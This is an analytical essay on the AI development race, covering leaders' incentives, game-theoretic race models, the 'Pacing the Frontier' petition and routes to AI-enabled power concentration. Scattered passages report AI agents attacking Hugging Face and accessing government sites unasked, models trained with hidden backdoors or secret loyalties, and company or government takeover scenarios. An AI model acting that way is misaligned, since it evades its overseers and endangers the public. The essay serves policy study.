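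Public statements are still useful because we can compare them with what the same person does later. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He listed five worries about this "country of geniuses in a datacenter":

- The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own.
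- Terrorists might use them to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- The speed of change might destabilise society in other ways.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he named AI companies themselves as a source of risk. But he rejected the claim that AI will inevitably try to seize power, which he thought rested on a vague theoretical argument. He wanted limited rules at first, and said much stronger ones would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

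By September, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not its competitors did the same. He changed his mind for the sort of reason he had named in January, which is some evidence that he meant what he said then.

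When an interviewer asked Altman in October how his view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Altman thought that preventing every hack and scam would mean severely restricting access to AI, and that people would do far more good with it than harm. He was willing to accept "bounded risks", which we understand, but not catastrophic ones. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply when developers don't know in advance which risks are bounded. OpenAI, for example, had not expected its own models to attack Hugging Face.

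The leaders also disagreed about who should have powerful AI. In July 2026 several of them published manifestos, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares. Hassabis proposed that an industry-funded body under federal oversight should test models before release. Jensen Huang favoured open models because they would help American programmers and network defenders, and he urged companies to sign a letter supporting such models. 235 companies signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argued that outsiders can't detect some failures in closed models, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments.

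Amodei answered the letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposed banning open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, because a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence took years. He also wanted to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

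Axios lists no manifesto by Altman, who drew on both sides' positions. OpenAI signed the letter on open models, although it mainly sells closed ones. Altman also said its researchers had helped shape *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Altman wanted the government to control those tools, so that no single company would decide when to use them.

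Each leader's position suits his business. Nvidia gains customers when more people run their own models. Meta competes on price, so it has less to lose if AI becomes cheap. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But this overlap is only weak evidence of insincerity, since people also build companies around what they already believe. A position that could hurt a leader's business is more informative. Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, while acknowledging that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition. However, the restrictions he favoured would also protect those companies.

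### What each group gains and risks

The table gives a rough view of each group's incentives. Individuals within a group may want something else entirely.

| Group | Gains from speed | Loses if things go wrong | How far ahead it looks | What would change its course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Wealth, fame and a say in how AGI turns out | The company, their reputation and possibly their lives | Decades in their plans, months in a race | A frightening incident; rivals who also slow down |
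| Directors | A stronger company and, for some, valuable shares | Reputation; time and money in lawsuits | One to three years, a typical term | Independent evidence that a model is dangerous |
| Investors | Higher share prices | What they invested, plus their share of any wider disaster | From one quarter to about ten years | Falling revenue; laws that make developers pay for harm |
| Chip suppliers | More orders | Export licences; sales to customers that fail | Two to five years, enough to build a factory | Export rules; customers who can't pay |
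| US officials | A lead over China; economic growth | Elections; national security | The next election | Angry voters; a major attack; credible Chinese restraint |
| Chinese officials | Military strength; less dependence on America | The party's control | The 2027 party congress and the five-year plans | AI that threatens party control; verified American restraint |
| Staff | Valuable shares; exciting work | Jobs and savings tied to one company | Until they can sell their shares | Colleagues who will act with them; legal protection |

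Most of these groups expect speed to benefit them sooner than a disaster would harm them. The main exception may be a large pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies. A catastrophe would damage nearly everything it owns, so it has a stronger financial reason to want caution than an investor who owns shares only in Anthropic. But such funds have little say over the developers.

Officials mostly cite China when they publicly justify moving fast. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the Treasury's argument that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. That silence is hard to interpret because a Chinese executive who publicly called for a slowdown might be contradicting the Communist Party. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing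 AI-made biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

### Whether ageing leaders want AGI to extend their lives

Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. Some people argue that both have a personal interest in reaching AGI quickly, because it might lead to medicine that keeps them alive. The argument holds only if a few years matter to them, AGI would produce the medicine in time, the chance of a longer life outweighs the danger of going faster, and this personal interest affects how they govern.

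A few years do matter at their age. An American man of 80 has about a 6% chance of dying within a year, and a man of 73 about 3%. Presidents get better medical care than most people, so their odds are probably somewhat better.

It is much less certain that the medicine would arrive in time. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. But curing particular diseases is easier than reversing ageing, and doctors would still need time to test a treatment on people.

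Even a leader who cared only about his own survival would have to weigh a longer life against the risk that AI kills him. He should reject a one-year delay if

*m* × *E* > *r* × (*N* + *E*)

where *m* is his chance of dying during that year, *E* is the number of extra years he can expect from AGI's medicine, *N* is the number he can expect without it, and *r* is how much the delay would reduce his risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a treatment that adds 40 years, so that *E* is 8. With *m* at 6% and *N* at about 8 years, Trump should reject the delay unless it reduces the risk by more than 3 percentage points. For Xi, with *m* at 3% and *N* at about 12 years, the threshold is 1.2 points.

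Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If one year cut the risk from 10% to 5%, both men would be better off waiting. A leader who thinks the danger is negligible would want to hurry, but almost any benefit of AI would be enough reason for him to do so.

There is a little evidence that Xi thinks about longevity. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century. He wasn't speaking for the public, which makes the remark more credible, but it had nothing to do with AI policy. Trump's record points the other way. In 2025 his administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research, by about 40%, which would be an odd choice if he hoped science would prolong his life.

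The prospect of a longer life gives both leaders a real incentive to pursue advanced AI, but there is hardly any evidence that it motivates either man's AI policy. Many much younger officials also want to beat China to AGI, so we don't need the leaders' ages to explain the policy. A leader who wanted to live longer could also fund AI for medicine while slowing down the most dangerous general models.

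### Whether different people would decide differently

A common argument is that replacing the leaders would change nothing, because anyone in their position would have to make the same choices. Quartz takes Amodei's January essay to imply that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow down, because the prize is so great. Lévesque's finding that companies with different legal forms behave alike also supports the argument. The argument assumes that everyone in the job faces the same incentives, that these leave only one workable choice, and that anyone who chooses differently will lose the job or the market to someone who doesn't.

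The companies' incentives are similar but not identical. Alphabet can pay for AI with its advertising profits, while Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it currently earns. Unlike most chief executives, Zuckerberg and Musk don't have to fear that shareholders will dismiss them.

AI companies also have more than one workable choice. Amodei refused the Department of War's terms despite Hegseth's threats, while OpenAI agreed to supply the military's classified networks. The companies' situations differed, because OpenAI was gaining a customer that Anthropic was about to lose. Still, another chief executive could easily have given in to Hegseth, and Anthropic held a record share sale after refusing.

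The last assumption is the strongest. Anthropic survived its refusal, but the Department replaced Claude within about seven months. Amodei's choice had a large effect on his company and a much smaller one on what the military could do with AI. Similarly, a cautious leader might keep one company from training a dangerous model while its competitors trained their own. The choice would matter more if that company were far ahead, or if others followed its example.

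The effect of replacing a leader also depends on who chooses the replacement. If the same founders and investors choose, they will probably look for someone who shares their aims. When OpenAI's board appointed a chief executive against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, he lasted only a few days.

In a 2005 paper, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individuals matter in politics by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with a country's economy, so a change in growth afterwards is likely to result from the change of leader. Jones and Olken found that leaders did affect growth, most strongly in autocracies, where fewer people could constrain them.

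The same reasoning probably applies to AI developers, although a company isn't a country and economic growth is a poor proxy for safety. Replacing Musk at SpaceX could change a great deal because he has so much control. Replacing one of Anthropic's seven founders would probably change less, unless the others were evenly divided.

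## How rivalry turns motives into risk

A leader who fears an AI catastrophe may still make one more likely by pressing ahead, because holding back could let a less careful rival win. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Yet on Mowshowitz's reading, it also told them that it would lose to its rivals without "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Axios reported.

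Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain how people with such fears can keep going.

### Two teams that both fear disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

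Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower will therefore stay behind if

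*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Safety at which the follower would draw level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
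| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The leader is equally capable in all three rows and never loses. The risk changes only because a more hostile follower would accept more danger to overtake the leader, which has to cut its precautions to prevent that.

The zero in the last row depends on the generous assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If Hubinger is right that nobody yet has a plan for superintelligence, even a patient leader with friendly rivals would be taking a serious risk.

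Some officials talk as if enmity were close to 1. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said of the Chinese in September, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Amodei's position is milder, but it leads to a similar limit. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Similarly, when enmity is 1 in the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety and no more, because it expects the follower to take no precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can put twice as much into safety, because the follower also has something to lose by being reckless.

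### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a much stronger reason to cut corners than a team that knows neither capability, which would accept a definite loss of safety for only a modest average gain in its chance of winning.

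In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. But when enmity and *μ* are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capabilities and 42% if they know everyone's.

Extra teams usually add danger because they narrow the gap between the best two. When all capabilities are public and both enmity (*e*) and the importance of skill (*μ*) are 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. In that case, with *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues still see merging teams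 as the most useful way to influence the number of teams, though a merger also concentrates power.

For released models, reality is close to the case where everyone knows everything. Independent testers rank each one, and only five points separated the top three developers in November. But companies don't know how good their rivals' unreleased models are. We shouldn't take any of the percentages as forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or say how much a given precaution slows development. The more believable result is the general one, that a close, hostile race gives everyone in it a reason to be less careful.

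### RAND's model of a race between countries

In the Armstrong model, teams choose how careful to be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would choose to be careful at all. In their model for the research organisation RAND, each country can either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Both choose at the same time, and exactly one will develop AGI first.

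The first country to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still wins with probability *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger, whoever wins. What a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back is

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

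before it pays *c*. Everything depends on whether this gain is larger than *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20%, so that the gain is 18.

| This country | The other country | Payoff to this country if *c* = 10 | Payoff to this country if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 78 | 58 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 42 | 22 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 60 | 40 |

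When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 60, although they would have got 70 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A believable promise from the other side to hold back doesn't help, because a country that trusts the promise still does better by accelerating. Only a penalty for accelerating, or a reward for holding back, would change the choice.

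When the cost is 30, each country prefers to match the other's choice, whether that is holding back or accelerating. This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing course alone. Either both hold back or both accelerate, and the second outcome is much worse for everyone. Reassuring each country that the other will hold back can be enough to prevent it. Given the payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 18/30, or 60%. If each country puts that chance at 50%, both will accelerate, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

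Abraham and colleagues then have the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, because those returns matter more. In the example with a cost of 10, if each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, mutual caution is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.9 more per round than abandoning it would. If the chance is 50%, caution must earn at least 8 more. An agreement to slow down therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is when it would do the most good.

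They conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the danger. This is a judgement about the present, since their mathematics allows either restraint or racing. The judgement assumes that governments either believe the prize outweighs the danger or cannot check what the other side is doing.

The model also assumes that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Holding back after a rival has accelerated therefore gains no safety, which is why it is never the better choice. Suppose instead that *c* rose from 30 with one country accelerating to 50 with two. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 22 by holding back and 20 by joining in. Holding back would be the better choice whatever its rival did, and the race would disappear. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this change would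 alter the game. A higher *c* with two countries accelerating is at least plausible, because two hurried projects have more chances to lose control of a system than one.

Another assumption is that a country that slows down doesn't slow its rival. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them with worse material to copy. If that raised *x* from 20% to 40%, the gain from accelerating would fall from 18 to 6. Even with a cost of only 10, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. How much *x* would rise depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which they would need to do less as their own research improved.

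RAND's model also treats each country as a single player that guides its companies. That assumption fits China better than the United States, where developers race one another and the government mostly makes requests.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once, so the signatories want Washington to help develop them.

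The AI workers want to be able to slow down later, with an outside party verifying that every company does so, but they are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Support for the statement is unusually broad for an industry full of rivals. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) reports an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, and notes that SpaceX was absent. By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures. Gottheimer,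 a Democratic congressman, also backed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

IFP, a Washington think tank, reported empirical evidence that AI research is rapidly becoming automated. It was less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, but thought some preparation was justified.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents when the person who signed meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. In RAND's terms, though, countries hold back only if each knows that the other thinks *c* is large, and a statement that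 understates its signatories' fears makes this harder to know.

### Why Anthropic waits for others

Anthropic supports slowing down, but most of its support is conditional. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in a company report that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as adding no further commitments.

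A sincere company might take this position for reasons given in the models. If Anthropic slowed down a lot and nobody followed, a rival would overtake it, and safety would then depend on the rival's precautions. Anthropic would also lose customers while still paying for computing. These are reasons to avoid a long delay, but they don't rule out short ones. Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks this year without waiting for others to do the same.

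Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, which proposes slowing the race, is currently leading it. A slowdown that kept every developer in its present position would suit Anthropic better than the others. They might refuse for that reason alone, even if they shared Anthropic's fears. A fair agreement would probably have to give the developers that are behind something, such as access to safety research or a limit that applied first to the most capable models.

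Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice (Amodei). If he is right, caution helps a company to hire, and so puts it at less of a disadvantage than Armstrong and colleagues assume. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how good the practices are, and he considers them far from adequate.

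### Which game the companies are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a coordination game equally well. The difference depends on what a company would do if it were certain that all the others had slowed down. If it would still race, promises to slow down are worthless without penalties, but if it would slow down too, the main task is to assure it that the others have done so.

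John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI developer Thinking Machines, evidently thinks a large part of the problem is that developers can't be certain about one another. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. There was a hint of such common knowledge in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the call within hours. But in both games, such statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, because a company that planned to race would also be glad to hear its rivals promise to stop.

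Attitudes to inspection are more revealing, since a company that would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too should want every company inspected, including itself. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators. OpenAI has said that it is writing a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, so this is only modest evidence that OpenAI would take advantage of a rival's restraint. The companies may also face different incentives, since a company far behind has more to gain from a rival's pause than the leader does.

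Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes races more dangerous. Inspection conflicts with this finding less than it seems to, because an agreement to slow down needs knowledge of precautions. Evaluators inside a company could confirm that it had finished its safety tests without revealing how good its next model was. However, a rival that learned of a long delay could still guess that the delayed model was powerful.

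### What happens when people play the race

People don't always behave as game theory predicts, so researchers have also watched them play. The most extensive exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and companies developing increasingly powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, races destabilised the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could lead every team to change course.

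These games are good for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's work instead of outpacing it, but they are poor evidence of how likely a race is. The designers decide what the technology can do and how much a team gains by hurrying, so the rules cause some of the racing. The findings are the organisers' observations, with no comparison group. The players also know that their decisions have no real consequences, which may make them more reckless or more willing to compromise than a real president would be.

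Laboratory experiments are much less realistic but easier to check. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of students repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 7 for real money. Everyone earned the most if all of them chose 7, but one low choice reduced everybody's pay, and those who had chosen the highest numbers lost the most. In groups of 14 to 16, choices soon fell towards 1, while most pairs who stayed together settled on 7. The students' interests didn't conflict, so the low choices came from doubt about what the others would do. Frontier developers are few enough that they might do better than the large groups, but they can't rely on trust alone, since a single careless company could undo the caution of the rest.

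### How far the race is a belief

In a coordination game, a belief about the other side can be self-fulfilling. In the example above, if each country thinks the other is less than 60% likely to hold back, both accelerate, and each then points to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI as a race could encourage people to cut corners, even if nobody was seriously racing yet.

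Alex Zhao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would do so first. Germany had given up any serious attempt in 1942. Allied investigators found good evidence of this in late 1944, but by then the project was well under way, and the work continued.

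Beliefs about a rival's intentions explain the rivalry with China better than the rivalry among American companies. The American companies can see one another's releases, compete for the same customers and lose revenue when they fall behind. They would still have that reason to hurry if their executives stopped talking about a race. American officials know far less about what China's leaders intend. Bessent predicts that the Chinese "won't pause", but they have never had to respond to a verifiable American offer to slow down together. He may be right. If the United States accelerates because of his prediction, however, China will have strong reason to do the same, and nobody will learn whether it would have accepted such an offer.

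The United States and China would need inspections to replace such guesses with evidence, and they have barely started. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help each side learn about the other's accidents, but it wouldn't show how fast either was training its next model.

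## Who could end up in lasting control

A developer or country that won the race to superintelligence would have a great advantage, but might not keep it for long. Powerful people need others to carry out their orders, and they can lose power when those others refuse. Lasting control would be much easier for someone whose AI could carry out the orders instead.

### Why rulers need other people

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Together they commanded almost every soldier and policeman in the country. But the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

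Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but Nixon needed only one willing official, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Larger projects need many more willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak.

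Rulers' dependence on other people also limits how long they stay in power. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He found that insiders, such as generals and ministers, had removed about two-thirds of them, more than popular uprisings had.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. A leader whose soldiers, officials and researchers were AI systems would always have someone to carry out orders that others refused. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and employees at frontier developers may be the first to lose this leverage. After a coup, the new ruler could also replace the people who had helped, removing the insiders who usually bring dictators down.

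### Loyal AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy. The most straightforward is for institutions to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to the institution's leader. A head of state could press the armed forces to build systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be careful with fully autonomous weapons, but think that competition with other countries could rush them. Loyal AI in civilian ministries would also be dangerous, because a government could use it to watch and censor its opponents without asking any official to take part.

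AI doesn't have to be more obedient than people. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If every AI soldier reliably refused illegal orders, a coup would be harder than it is now. But Anthropic can change the constitution, which covers only its general-access models, and an army could ask for a more compliant model.

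AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the public while advancing the interests of a small group. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here, especially if they have already replaced their staff with loyal AI. A chief executive could then have those systems build the same loyalty into the next generation without any other person knowing. Governments and armies might later adopt models descended from the compromised ones.

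Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour is possible and hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A year later, Anthropic asked four teams to find an aim that colleagues had hidden in a model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model requests as a customer would, did not. Most governments have no more access than the fourth team had, so giving outside evaluators the same access as employees would help a great deal. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, which might be easier or harder to find.

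The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government keep the best systems for themselves. They could use the systems' skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design to gain power gradually, until they were strong enough to stage a coup. They would not need to tamper with the AI's loyalties, because nobody else would have anything comparable. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than their products, though nothing suggests that either company has used them this way.

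Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent providers. The Department of War has moved in that direction since its dispute with Anthropic, although it did so to stop depending on a supplier that could refuse it.

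The report is about taking over a country. In a forum post, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that similar methods might work for taking over the world, and that the best first step could be a coup in whichever country leads in AI. Going from one country to the whole world is much more speculative, because other countries would have nuclear weapons, their own AI and plenty of warning after the first coup.

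### Estimates of the risk, route by route

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer called nonplus (2026), estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80% chance and the second a 50% chance would put the chance that both hold and this outcome occurs at about 9%. The threshold of 25 is also high enough that world government by China's whole Politburo, which had 24 members when its current term began in 2022, would count.

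Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who works with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, these routes are less likely because officials in the company's own government can notice the company's growing power and stop it.

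These estimates have wide ranges. They combine gut feelings about each route with a simple model, but the model's inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Small errors in those inputs can compound. If a route required four separate events, its overall chance would be 6% if each event had a 50% chance, and 13% if each had a 60% chance. Few people could say whether their intuition about a coup was nearer 50% or 60%, so the difference between 8% for companies and about 15% for everything else shouldn't count for much on its own. The argument about governments matters more, because we can compare it with what governments have done.

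### Whether a company could overpower its government

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, is more worried about companies. Her *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) argues that the near-tie between the leading developers could end quickly once AI does AI research about as well as people. If research then ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. The leader's AI might become so capable that no other system or human institution could defend against it. If that AI were Claude, for example, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against it.

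Such a company could gain power by selling its AI to the police and the army, which would come to depend on it completely. If the AI were loyal to the company, Cotra writes, the effect would be like having "foreign double agents" run the US government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A rival three months behind would speed up too, and reach the same level three months later unless the leader prevented it. The leader would therefore have to make its advantage permanent very quickly. It is easier to imagine designing weapons in three months than building enough of them, since building factories and obtaining materials takes time even if the research doesn't. Cotra accepts that a lot depends on how fast AI improves.

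Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a project run by one or more governments. The company's government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over or threaten to. A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking, but that is harder than sending police to a company's office.

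The US government certainly has the force, and its treatment of Anthropic showed that it was willing to punish a company, but its monitoring is weak. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the White House accord of September created no public authority to receive reports from the companies or penalise them. That month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier, which the company had not noticed at first. A government that learns about a model mainly from its developer may be late to notice a rapid gain in power.

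The Anthropic dispute is also less reassuring than it looks, because the Department of War had comparable models to switch to. In Cotra's scenario, the government would have no comparable model and would depend on the company it was trying to discipline.

Even if a government stopped a company from taking control, the government's own leaders might take it instead. A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the president's administration controlling what the most advanced AI was trained to value. Forethought also expects the government to step in, and worries that it would set up its own project in haste. Whoever took control would then have both the AI and the army. A president could also share power with a company instead of restraining it, which is one of nonplus's two largest routes. If governments can stop companies, we should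 expect fewer coups by chief executives acting alone, but that doesn't make lasting control by a small group unlikely.

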